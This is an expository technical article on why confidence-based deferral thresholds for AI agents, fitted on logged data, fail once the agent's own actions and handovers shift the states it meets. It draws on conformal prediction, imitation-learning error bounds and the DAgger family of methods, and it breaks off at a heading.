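# How an agent's own actions invalidate deferral thresholds fitted on logged data

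## What a deferral threshold is and why acting can invalidate it

A deferral threshold is a cut-off on a confidence score. An automated agent that works through a task step by step computes the score for each action it is about to take. It acts if the score is high enough and otherwise hands the decision to a person or a larger, more expensive model. Designers usually choose the cut-off from records that predate the agent's deployment, looking for a value above which actions were wrong no more than, say, 2% of the time. But those records describe the situations some earlier decision-maker got into. Once the agent runs, its own actions and handovers determine which situations come next, so the error rate above the cut-off may exceed 2%.

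The "reject option", which lets a classifier decline a doubtful case, was about sixty years old when Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to modern image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Learning to defer, which sends the declined case to an expert, is much newer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) credits it to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

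### The parts of a deferral rule

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a system simple enough to show all its parts. The agent is a small language model doing chores in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated house. At each step, the simulator describes what is in view and the model answers with a command, such as opening a drawer. The *state* is everything about the situation at one step that bears on what happens next, including where the agent stands, what it holds and what it has already tried. A *policy* gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in one task, here at most 50.

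The score in this system measures uncertainty, so low values are good. It is the average negative log-probability that the small model gave to the pieces of text in its own command. With u for the score and τ for the threshold, the deferral rule is:

- if u ≤ τ, carry out the small model's command;
- if u > τ, discard it and carry out the command of a large model, the helper.

*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses the same formula for a model on a local device with a helper in the cloud. Other authors use confidence instead of uncertainty and reverse the inequality, which makes no substantive difference.

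The policy that runs in the house is therefore a mixture of the small model's and the large model's, in proportions set by τ. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) makes this explicit for treatment decisions, where a patient's future depends on some mixture of the algorithm's choices and the clinician's. Each mixture has its own state distribution, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs while it runs, so moving τ changes both which proposals the rule accepts and which states the agent makes proposals in. The standard ways of choosing a threshold come from settings like classifying unrelated photographs, where the threshold has no effect on which photographs the classifier sees.

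### Fitting the threshold on logged data

The simplest method requires only counting. Piatrashyn and colleagues ran the small model alone for 100 episodes of ALFWorld, a total of 2,411 steps, and recorded its uncertainty at each step. They wanted about five calls to the large model per episode, so they treated every recorded value as a candidate for τ and chose the one that would have produced an average closest to five.

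That procedure meets a target for how often the agent defers. A target for errors takes more work, because somebody has to mark each logged action as right or wrong. With those labels in hand, one can sort the logged steps from most to least confident and walk down the list, keeping two running counts: the steps accepted so far and the wrong ones among them. Their ratio is the accepted-error rate at that cut-off:

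accepted-error rate = (wrong actions accepted) / (all actions accepted).

The natural choice is the loosest cut-off at which the ratio still meets the target, since every handover costs money or somebody's attention.

This can go wrong even when the agent's actions have no influence on anything. As the cut-off loosens, each correct action that comes in lowers the ratio and each wrong one raises it. Choosing the loosest cut-off at which the ratio is under the target therefore tends to select one where the ratio is low by chance, and a score that ranks cases well does not by itself prevent this. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an exact example in which a published rule of this kind misses its target even though the new cases come from the same source as the old.

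Geifman and El-Yaniv guard against such luck by replacing the raw ratio with an upper confidence bound, computed from the binomial distribution and adjusted for the number of cut-offs tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they asked for at most 2% error. The classifier answered 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. The bound is justified here because they split a validation set at random, using one half to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

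*Split conformal prediction* reaches a threshold by another route. It produces a set of candidate answers instead of one, and the aim is for the set to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. That rate is the *coverage*. (Confusingly, work on the reject option uses the same word for the share of cases the classifier answers.) Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure:

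1. Fit a model on one part of the data and keep n cases aside for calibration.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when answer y looks odd for input x. For a model picking from a list of options, one minus the probability it gives to y will do.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer in each of the n calibration cases.
4. Let q̂ be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these n scores, where α is the tolerated rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.
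5. For a new input x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

With 400 calibration cases and α = 10%, q̂ is the 361st smallest score. The set then contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is, though a poor model yields large sets. The guarantee follows from ranking the new case's score together with the 400 calibration scores. If nothing sets the new case apart from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 361 with probability 361/401, just over 90%.

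The clause "if nothing sets it apart" is the whole assumption. It is called *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the 401 cases in any way leaves their joint probability the same. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the converse does not hold, so exchangeability is a little weaker than the usual assumption of independent sampling.

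*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) turns prediction sets into a deferral rule. A language model lists four possible next steps for a robot, plus the option "none of these". If the prediction set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks a person. Provided the person always picks the right option when the set contains it, a robot with a single decision to make fails only when the set omits the right option, which happens in at most α of cases. Because α is a share of all cases, including those that went to the person, the error rate can be higher among the robot's unaided actions. If α is 10% and the robot acts alone half the time, as many as 20% of those actions could be wrong without breaching the guarantee. A threshold that meets a target for coverage may miss one for the accepted-error rate, the share of unaided actions that are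 wrong, and vice versa.

Both targets still depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues say that a multi-step task violates this assumption, because what the robot does at one step influences what it sees at the next. They therefore could not apply the ordinary guarantee step by step.

### Three causes of failure

Some changes would occur even with no agent present, such as a website getting a new layout or a hospital's patients growing older. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that influence the things they predict, uses the standard term "exogenous" for such changes and gives the aging population as its example.

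*The agent's actions change the states.* If an agent puts the wrong bowl in the microwave, it must choose its next action in a state that rarely appears in logs from a careful person. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs, with content recommendation as the main case. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same feedback as the reason earlier conformal guarantees do not cover systems that gather their own data.

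Deferrals change later states even when the agent makes no mistakes. Piatrashyn and colleagues fitted their threshold on episodes in which the large model never took part. When it does take part, it moves the agent into states the small model would not have reached by itself, so the uncertainty scores at later steps come from a different distribution than the logged ones. They acknowledge the resulting mismatch between planned and actual calls, and report that it was mild in their experiments. Joshi and colleagues treat the effect as central. They argue that deferring now alters both the patient's long-term outcome and the likelihood of deferring again, so a rule that judges each step in isolation leaves out these later effects.

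This distinction affects which remedy will work. New logs from the same careful person will capture a new website layout, but they will contain no more of the agent's mistakes than the old logs did. Farzaneh and Simeone calibrate each candidate threshold separately on whole episodes with deferral switched on, so their data include the effects of both actions and handovers. Their guarantee still assumes that later episodes come from the same distribution as the calibration episodes, and a new layout would violate that assumption.

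The changes caused by actions and by deferrals together make up the *policy-induced shift*. In the convenient case, this is a *covariate shift*, meaning that the frequencies of states change but the chance of an error in any given state does not. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025), a paper on automatic control, describes a running controller in these terms. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that if the environment itself does not change, the new policy is the only difference between past and future, and the agent's designers know that policy exactly. They can use it to compute importance weights, which correct for how much more often a case occurs under the new policy than in the logs.

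Correcting the input frequencies is not always enough. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) deals with environments where many other agents change their behavior when the controller changes, so the same input may lead to a different outcome.

### A two-state example

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be when the shift is of the convenient kind. Suppose an agent meets only two kinds of state. In a *routine* state the task is going as planned. In an *off-track* state an earlier mistake is still in place, say a form filled in for the wrong customer. The threshold is fixed, and it works as follows:

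- in routine states the rule accepts 80% of the agent's actions, and 1% of the accepted ones are wrong;
- in off-track states the rule accepts 98%, and 30% of the accepted ones are wrong;
- an accepted error in a routine state leads off track;
- only a handover to the helper leads back.

The logs come from a careful human operator. Out of 10,000 logged steps, 9,800 are routine and 200 (2%) are off track. The rule would accept 7,840 of the routine steps and 196 of the off-track ones, or 8,036 in total. About 137 of the accepted steps (1.7%) are wrong, which is below the 2% target, so the threshold passes.

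Now the agent runs. From a routine state it goes off track with probability 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008 per step. From an off-track state it returns with probability 0.02, the chance of a handover. The share of off-track steps climbs until as many moves lead out of that state as into it, which happens at

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.02) = 28.6%.

Of 10,000 steps, about 7,143 are now routine and 2,857 are off track. The rule accepts the action at 8,514 of the 10,000 steps, and 897 of those accepted actions are wrong.

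| | Logged data | Agent running |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in off-track states | 2% | 28.6% |
| Wrong among accepted, routine states | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong among accepted, off-track states | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong among accepted, all states | 1.7% | 10.5% |
| Steps deferred to the helper | 19.6% | 14.9% |

The accepted-error rate is more than five times its target because the mix of states changed, even though the score is as accurate as before in each kind of state. Deferrals fell because the agent now spends more time in states where the rule almost never defers. Anyone using the deferral rate as a sign of health would conclude that the agent needed less help than expected.

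Collecting more logs from the same operator would not have helped. More data fixes the chance dips in measured error that Wang, Ye and colleagues analyze, but here it would only make the 1.7% estimate more precise. A breakdown by kind of state would have been more informative, because off-track steps make up 2.4% of the accepted actions in the logs but 43% of the accepted errors. In practice, though, nobody labels logged steps as routine or off track, and a real agent has far more than two kinds of state.

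The off-track share of 28.6% is a long-run figure. If every task begins in a routine state and lasts 50 steps, the off-track share averages 13% over the task and the accepted-error rate averages 5.5%. In longer tasks, the accepted-error rate comes closer to its long-run value of 10.5%. Imitation learning theory gives a general bound on how error depends on task length.

The assumption that agents do worse after their own mistakes has decent support. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model, Qwen3-8B, in ALFWorld's simulated households. It completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed commands, but 6.7% when failed commands and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history. Hard tasks produce both failed commands and failed tasks, so this comparison is weak evidence that one causes the other. The researchers therefore branched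 runs from identical points, with the house unchanged and the same number of actions left, and inserted failed commands into the history of some. Success dropped by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than it did after harmless insertions of equal length. This causal effect is modest, but it excludes any damage a wrong action does to the house itself. It also implies that the state must include the agent's history.

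The assumption that only a handover leads back on track is too pessimistic. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. They recovered from 66 of 201 errors on the Web tasks and 659 of 1,202 on the rest. Suppose that half of the accepted errors in the example clear up without help after five steps on average, while the other half last until a handover, which takes 50 steps. The off-track share then settles at 18% and the accepted-error rate at 7.2%, which is lower than the earlier 10.5% but still more than three times the target.

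Far more depends on the 98% of off-track actions that the rule accepts because the score stays confident in states where the agent does badly. The evidence on whether scores behave this way is mixed. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that their small model grew less certain as a failing episode got worse, so handovers became more frequent late in the task. Farzaneh and Simeone observed the opposite within a single step, where longer reasoning could make a model more confident in a poor action and so prevent a needed handover. If the rule in the example accepted only 50% of off-track actions, the agent would be back on track after two steps on average, off-track states would make up 1.6% of the total, and the accepted-error rate would settle at 1.3%, well within the target. The two versions have similar accepted-error rates on the operator's logs, 1.4% and 1.7%.

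## Errors change the states a policy meets (imitation learning, 1989 to 2011)

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded decisions. Its simplest form, *behavior cloning*, treats the records as ordinary labeled data, with the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. A cloned policy shares a weakness with a threshold fitted on logged data, since both pass their tests on the expert's states and then run on states that result from their own actions. Most of the theory about how much this can hurt performance comes from imitation learning, and it applies to deferral with some care.

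### A van that learned to steer

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network used a coarse camera image and a laser range image to choose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road pictures, and the van followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

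In his 1989 paper on ALVINN, a neural network that steers a vehicle, Pomerleau planned to train the network next on real images while a person drove. He expected that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the center of the road after a mistake. This was a prediction, and the paper reports no crash at the road's edge.

A human driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau's follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, added artificial ones. Software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, and corrected the steering direction to match. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could steer the van at its top speed of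 20 miles per hour.

This fix works because geometry determines the correct steering for a van that is 75 centimeters too far left. Few tasks allow such a calculation. For example, if someone fills in a form for the wrong customer, no formula can derive the right next action from a record of a form completed correctly.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a linear model that learned to steer a car in a video game from screenshots of a person's driving. Its error on held-out screenshots was close to its training error, and the model was flexible enough for the task, yet the car soon left the road. A small steering error moves the car off center, where the screen looks unlike most of the training data. Another error is then more likely, and near the edge of the road the model has almost no relevant training data. More recordings of the same good driving did not help.

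### From a small error rate to a quadratic cost

Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert meets in a task of T steps. Let each step cost between 0 and 1. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the learner would make Tε of them per task on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the penalty can grow with the square of the horizon instead. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

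learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

A short proof appears in work from the same period by Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. It rests on the first error, and for an expert and a learner who each have one fixed action per state it goes like this:

1. Let the expert perform the task, and at every state check what the learner would have done. Up to the first disagreement the two take the same actions, so they meet the same states with the same probabilities.
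2. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the task is at most the sum of the chances at the separate steps, which is Tε.
3. A run without any disagreement costs exactly what the expert's run costs.
4. A run with a disagreement costs at most T, because there are T steps and none costs more than 1.

The extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T. This bound has to hold whatever the learner does after its first error, because ε was measured only on the expert's states and gives no information about others.

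To see how close a real failure might come to this bound, suppose the learner errs with probability ε = 1% at each step until its first error and then gets every remaining step wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the sum for this case. In a task of T steps, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and results in T − t + 1 wrong steps, including step t. Summing over all t for a 50-step task gives 10.9 expected errors.

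| Steps in the task | Errors if mistakes do not feed back (Tε) | Errors if the learner never recovers | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 6.25 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Doubling the horizon from 25 to 50 steps multiplies the errors by 3.6. The errors are also spread unevenly across runs, which the average doesn't show. At 50 steps, about 60% of runs have no errors and the other 40% average nearly 28 wrong steps, so someone who watched only a few runs could easily see no errors.

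The bound of 25 is well above 10.9, but some tasks reach it. Suppose a learner is wrong half the time at the first step and would match the expert at every other step of the expert's runs. Its average error on the expert's states is still 1%, but half its runs fail from the start. Each failed run has 50 wrong steps, so the average across all runs is 25. In the example that Ross and colleagues cite from the earlier paper, the learner similarly incurs the full cost T with probability Tε and otherwise incurs the same cost as the expert. An average error rate over logged steps therefore omits important information about how early in the task the errors come.

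Recovering by chance does little to reduce the number of mistakes. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006), whose formula corresponds to an error that persists until a second error cancels it. With the same 50 steps and 1% error rate, the formula gives 9.4 expected mistakes.

### The first accepted error

With a deferral rule in place, a bad proposal does no harm if the rule hands the step to the helper. The run leaves the logged states only when the rule accepts a wrong action. Suppose the rule would accept a share a of the logged steps, and a share r of those accepted actions would be wrong. An accepted error then occurs at a logged step with probability a × r, which takes the place of ε:

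- the chance of leaving the logged states within T steps is at most T × a × r;
- the extra cost is at most T² × a × r.

Putting the accepted-error rate r itself in place of ε is simpler and errs on the safe side, since a cannot exceed 1.

In the two-state example of the previous section, a × r is 0.008 in routine states, so a 50-step task that starts in one has at most a 50 × 0.008 = 40% chance of going off track. The actual chance is 33%. The bound on the number of off-track steps is much looser, at 20 compared with an actual average of 6.5, because it counts all 50 steps as off track after one error, whereas the helper in the example sometimes brings the agent back.

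By the same arithmetic, a 2% target for the accepted-error rate does not rule out an accepted error in every 50-step task, because 50 × 2% is 100%. To keep the chance of an accepted error in a task below 5%, the rate would have to be 0.1%. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independently sampled accepted actions with no errors.

All of this assumes that the helper acts as the logged decision-maker did. Suppose the rule defers at 20% of steps and the helper departs from the logged expert's choice at 5% of those. These departures occur at 1% of all steps, which is more than the 0.8% from accepted errors. The helper's choice may well be better, but it still leads to states where nobody has measured the agent's error rate.

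The source of the logs matters for the same reason. If they come from the agent running alone, as in Piatrashyn and colleagues' system, the argument can stop holding at the first handover, before any error is accepted.

The argument counts every run as lost after the first accepted error, so it does not assume that the helper can repair damage. A capable helper can do better than the bound if the rule calls it in time. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a bicycle that has already begun an unavoidable fall. Asking an expert what to do at that point wastes the expert's effort.

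### DAgger: labels on the learner's own states

Li and Zhang (2024) distinguish offline imitation, which learns from fixed demonstrations, from interactive imitation, in which the learner can question the expert. The best-known interactive method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Record the expert performing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
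2. Run that policy. At every state it reaches, have the expert name the right action, but let the policy's own action take effect.
3. Add these labeled states to all the earlier data.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
5. After N rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the policy drifts toward the edge of the road, the next round's data will include situations near the edge and the expert's actions for getting back.

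The guarantee has two parts. One concerns a policy whose error rate is ε on *its own* states. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare runs in which the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert finishes the task, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to T. Raising k by one changes a single decision, in a state the learner reached by itself. On average that decision is wrong with probability ε, and it adds at most u. Summing the T differences gives

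learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε.

With T = 50, ε = 1% and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.5. If the expert needs up to five steps' worth of cost to repair a mistake, it is 2.5. If a mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 25. Labels on the learner's own states thus bring the cost down to order Tε only where the expert can recover from what the learner does. (If cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the condition holds automatically.)

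The other part explains how to find a policy with a low error rate on its own states when those states change with the policy. Ross and colleagues treat each round as a move in a repeated game. In round i, any policy's loss is its error on the states that round i's policy visited, so the loss of round i's policy is its error on its own states. A learning method has *no regret* if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. With such a method, the policies' average error on their own states approaches the error of the best single policy on the combined data, and at least one policy in the sequence does at least as well as the average.

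DAgger trains on all the data collected so far, which is a no-regret strategy if the loss is strongly convex, a curvature condition that deep neural networks generally don't meet. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to T, even with unlimited data in each round. The guarantee is weak if no available policy does well on the combined data. According to Bagnell, either the learning problem becomes too hard or one of the policies, not necessarily the last, imitates well.

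The experiments fit the theory. In a racing game on a track that floats in space, the cloned policy kept falling off no matter how many laps of expert driving it had trained on, three to four times per lap according to Bagnell. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each using one lap of about 1,000 labeled images, the policy never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its data never showed Mario pressed against one. The cloned policy often got stuck in that position. DAgger's policies learned to get free and covered about 3,000 units of stages roughly 4,250 units long.

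A third test shows that DAgger's advantage over cloning depends heavily on how strongly earlier predictions affect later inputs. The task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using each predicted letter as a clue to the next. Cloning reached 83.6% accuracy and DAgger 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that only a small part of the input depends on earlier predictions in this task, so errors compound little.

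DAgger needs many labels. Twenty rounds of the racing game require about 20,000 steering corrections, and Judah and colleagues consider it impractical to question human experts this often. They also tested an older method by Chernova and Veloso (2009), which pauses the policy and asks the expert whenever uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The method's automatic procedure for setting the threshold was not always effective and depended heavily on the initial training data. Later variants of DAgger also use thresholds to decide when to ask.

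DAgger only partly fixes the problem for a deferral threshold. Labels on the agent's own steps would have revealed the failure in the two-state example immediately. But DAgger uses those labels to retrain the whole policy, whereas refitting a threshold changes only one number. If the score is as high in off-track states as in routine ones, no threshold will separate the errors from the good actions, however representative the data.

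### When plain imitation is good enough

Behavior cloning often works well in practice, which the worst-case bound leaves unexplained. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, account for it by dividing problems into three regimes:

- In the *easy* regime, the learner is capable of representing the expert's policy exactly. Enough data drives ε to zero, and T² times zero is zero.
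- In the *hard* regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, and its mistakes lead to states the expert never visits. Without further access to the expert, a cost of order T²ε is unavoidable in the worst case.
- In the *Goldilocks* regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy either, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach, if only rarely.

In the Goldilocks regime, no state is more than C times as common under the learner as under the expert, so the learner's error rate on its own states is at most Cε. The extra cost of cloning is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. In the two-state example, off-track steps make up 28.6% of steps under the learner in the long run and 2% under the expert, so C is about 14. Accepted errors would occur at 1.37% of logged steps, which limits them to about 20% of steps when the agent runs. The actual figure is 9%.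 Spencer and colleagues correct for the difference in state frequencies by using a simulator to reweight the demonstrations. Under further conditions, this yields a cost of order Tε without new questions to the expert.

They also argue that the field's usual benchmarks all belong to the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 500 out of 500 at balancing a pole on a cart, and it slightly outscored the expert, 4,605 to 4,487, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It scored below the expert on Ant, a four-legged robot, 3,353 to 4,186, though both Ant scores varied widely. So success on such benchmarks is poor evidence that compounding errors are a minor problem elsewhere.

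Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns to brake because it braked a moment ago. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, so the error on held-out data is tiny. On the road, if the car brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input to its next decision, and it keeps braking. In 2019, De Haan and colleagues attributed such failures to the learner mistaking the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those experiments observed every relevant variable, so limited data and a limited model are enough to explain the failures. On either account, when a policy takes its own past actions as input, its errors can compound directly, even if its surroundings hardly change.

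In the easy regime with finite data, ε is small but above zero, and the quadratic cost may still seem to threaten. Whether it materializes depends partly on what one counts. Step 2 of the first-error argument adds up T separate error rates to limit the share of runs that contain a disagreement. With complete expert episodes, one can bound that share directly. Call it ρ; the extra cost is at most ρT. Suppose the expert's policy is one of M fixed policies the learner can choose from, and the learner picks one that agrees with the expert throughout n recorded episodes. A policy that disagrees in more than a share ρ of episodes gets through all n with probability below (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the chosen policy satisfies

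ρ ≤ ln(M/δ) / n.

For a million policies, 1,000 episodes and δ = 5%, ρ is at most 1.7%. The extra cost over 50 steps is at most 0.84, and this bound grows in proportion to T. If we knew only that the error rate per step was at most 1.7%, the bound would be T²ε, or 42.

This linear growth requires that M stay the same as tasks get longer. If the learner must learn an action for each of S states separately at each of T time steps, ln M grows with S × T and the growth becomes quadratic in T again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves a bound of order ST²/n for cloning and constructs environments in which errors compound for any learner restricted to the demonstrations.

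Counting errors by episode is useful for thresholds too. Suppose the rule would have accepted 30 wrong actions in 100 logged episodes of 50 steps, all in the same 3 episodes. The error rate per step is 0.6%, and multiplying it by the episode length T gives a bound of 30% on the chance of leaving the logged states. Counting the episodes that contain errors gives an estimate of 3% without that multiplication, though the margin of error is wide with so few episodes. Both methods make the same assumptions about the helper.

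Other recent work limits how far this good news extends. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that the learner often cannot reproduce the expert's behavior, even when the expert demonstrates by remote control of an identical robot. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) deals with actions such as steering angles or forces, where a learner almost never matches the expert exactly, so an argument based on when the two first disagree is of no use. For smooth policies, the paper constructs tasks in which the lower bound on the loss grows by a factor of 17/16 per step until it reaches a ceiling. Over 48 steps, that multiplies a small initial error by 18.

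*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) recovers a version of the first-error argument by adding a stability condition, under which small differences in action cause only limited differences later. Its proof assigns the full loss over T steps only to runs in which at least one deviation exceeds a tolerance.

The objection about experts whom the learner cannot reproduce applies especially to deferral, because designers add a larger model or a person as a helper when the agent cannot match them everywhere. A good score could still put the combined system in the easy regime if it led the system to defer in every state where the agent would go wrong, but it would have to detect errors in states the logs barely cover.

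## Thresholds for asking an expert during training (2016 to 2021)

Between 2016 and 2021, robotics researchers tried to reduce the number of expert labels that DAgger needs by letting the robot act alone where it seemed reliable and giving the expert control elsewhere. Their methods required a deferral threshold but differed in which states they used to set it.

### SafeDAgger: a threshold from the expert's driving

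In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a network to steer a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The network received only camera images, while the expert was a program that had access to the exact position of every car.

For a state s, let d(s) be the squared difference between the learner's steering angle and the helper's. Ideally, the helper would take over whenever d(s) exceeds some tolerance τ, but nobody can compute d(s) without asking the helper. Zhang and Cho therefore trained a classifier to predict from the image whether d(s) is above τ. With f(s) for the predicted probability, the rule is:

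- if f(s) < 0.5, the learner drives;
- if f(s) ≥ 0.5, the helper drives.

They set τ to 0.0025 because that value classed about 20% of the initial training examples, all from the helper's own driving, as unsafe. On three new tracks, the combined system drove perfectly, and the helper had control 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it. The share of unsafe states in the logs therefore predicted the helper's workload poorly. The learner's actions may not explain the whole gap, since the tracks were new and the classifier only approximates the ideal rule. The 20% figure was a convention and was not based on a tolerable crash rate.

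After each round of driving, SafeDAgger retrains the learner and the classifier on a larger set of labeled states. The new states come from the combined system, which is an improvement, but the helper labels only those where the classifier predicted disagreement. States where the classifier wrongly predicted agreement get no labels, so those errors are missing from the new data.

Zhang and Cho argue that their method inherits much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if τ rises gradually until the learner always drives. At that point the deferral rule has no effect and the method is the same as DAgger. In their experiments they kept τ fixed, because the helper's share of the driving fell anyway as the learner improved.

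### EnsembleDAgger: disagreement and doubt

A single tolerance for disagreement is too strict on an open road and too loose next to a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added a second score to address this. They trained several networks on the same task and used the variance of the networks' proposed actions as a measure of doubt. The networks tend to agree near the training data and to diverge far from it. The learner may act only if both conditions hold:

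- the squared distance between the networks' average action and the expert's action is at most τ;
- the variance of the networks' actions is at most χ.

Checking the first condition requires the expert's action, so this rule protects the robot during training but saves the expert less work. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, has the expert supply an action at every time step.

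Menda and colleagues compared the two scores on a simulated pendulum. They chose τ and χ so that each condition, used alone, let the learner act in the same share of a uniform grid of angles and speeds. The states that passed the variance test were close to the training data. Those that passed the disagreement test were scattered, and many were dangerous, because an untrained network sometimes matches the expert by coincidence.

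A uniform grid matches neither the expert's state distribution nor the robot's, and it is impractical for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. In their other experiments, Menda and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, and they acknowledge that they have no method for choosing them. Even with χ fixed, the rule changed from round to round. The variance shrinks around each newly labeled state, so the region where the learner could act grew.

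The variance score also assumes that experts avoid danger, which would make familiar states mostly safe. This assumption fails for tasks like threading a needle, where every demonstration passes through the difficult spot.

### LazyDAgger: separate thresholds for starting and ending a handover

With a single threshold, the helper returns control as soon as the score is on the safe side, leaving the robot at the edge of the region where it needs help. Suppose a car drifts one unit farther from the center of its lane each step the robot drives, moves one unit closer each step the helper drives, and is handed to the helper at distance 4.

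If the handover also ends as soon as the distance is below 4, the car alternates between 3 and 4, and the robot acts only at distance 3. If the helper instead keeps control until the car is back at the center, the robot acts at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The helper takes half of all steps either way, but waiting until the car is back at the center reduces handovers from one every two steps to one every eight.

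Suppose also that 10% of the robot's actions are wrong at distance 3 and 1% are wrong closer in. The accepted-error rate is then 10% with the single threshold and 3.25% with two, although the threshold for starting a handover is the same in both cases. That threshold therefore cannot be calibrated without knowing when handovers end. Between the two thresholds, whoever had control at the previous step keeps it, so the car's position does not determine who acts. Any analysis of the state distribution must therefore include the current controller in the state.

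Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, built such a rule on top of SafeDAgger:

- while the robot has control, hand over if the classifier predicts that d(s) is at least β_H;
- while the helper has control, return it if the actual d(s) is below β_R, which is normally smaller than β_H.

The second test needs no classifier, because once the helper is acting, software can compare the helper's action with the one the robot would have taken.

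The starting value of β_H again marks about 20% of the expert's data as unsafe. The researchers then raised β_H and lowered β_R by hand while watching performance and the amount of supervision. The final values therefore reflect the states the combined system visited, but only through trial and error. Each change meant running the experiment again, and Hoque and colleagues list this burden on the supervisor as a problem to solve.

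Their main physical test was a robot arm that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. They trained a policy on 20 demonstrations, froze it, and ran ten trials with each method:

| | No helper | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Changes of control, both directions | – | 53 | 21 |
| Helper's actions | – | 34 | 43 |
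| Robot's actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

Each rule had only ten trials, but if the two were equally good, a gap as large as 2 versus 8 successes would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Because β_R equalled β_H in this test, the improvement came from ending handovers based on the actual disagreement instead of the classifier's prediction, not from a gap between the thresholds. In five of the eight failures under SafeDAgger's rule, the helper repeatedly left too early and the trial ran out of its 15 allowed actions. The other three failures, and both failures under LazyDAgger's rule, occurred because the classifier missed a large disagreement and never called the helper, which a better rule for ending handovers cannot fix.

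### ThriftyDAgger: a budget measured on the robot's states

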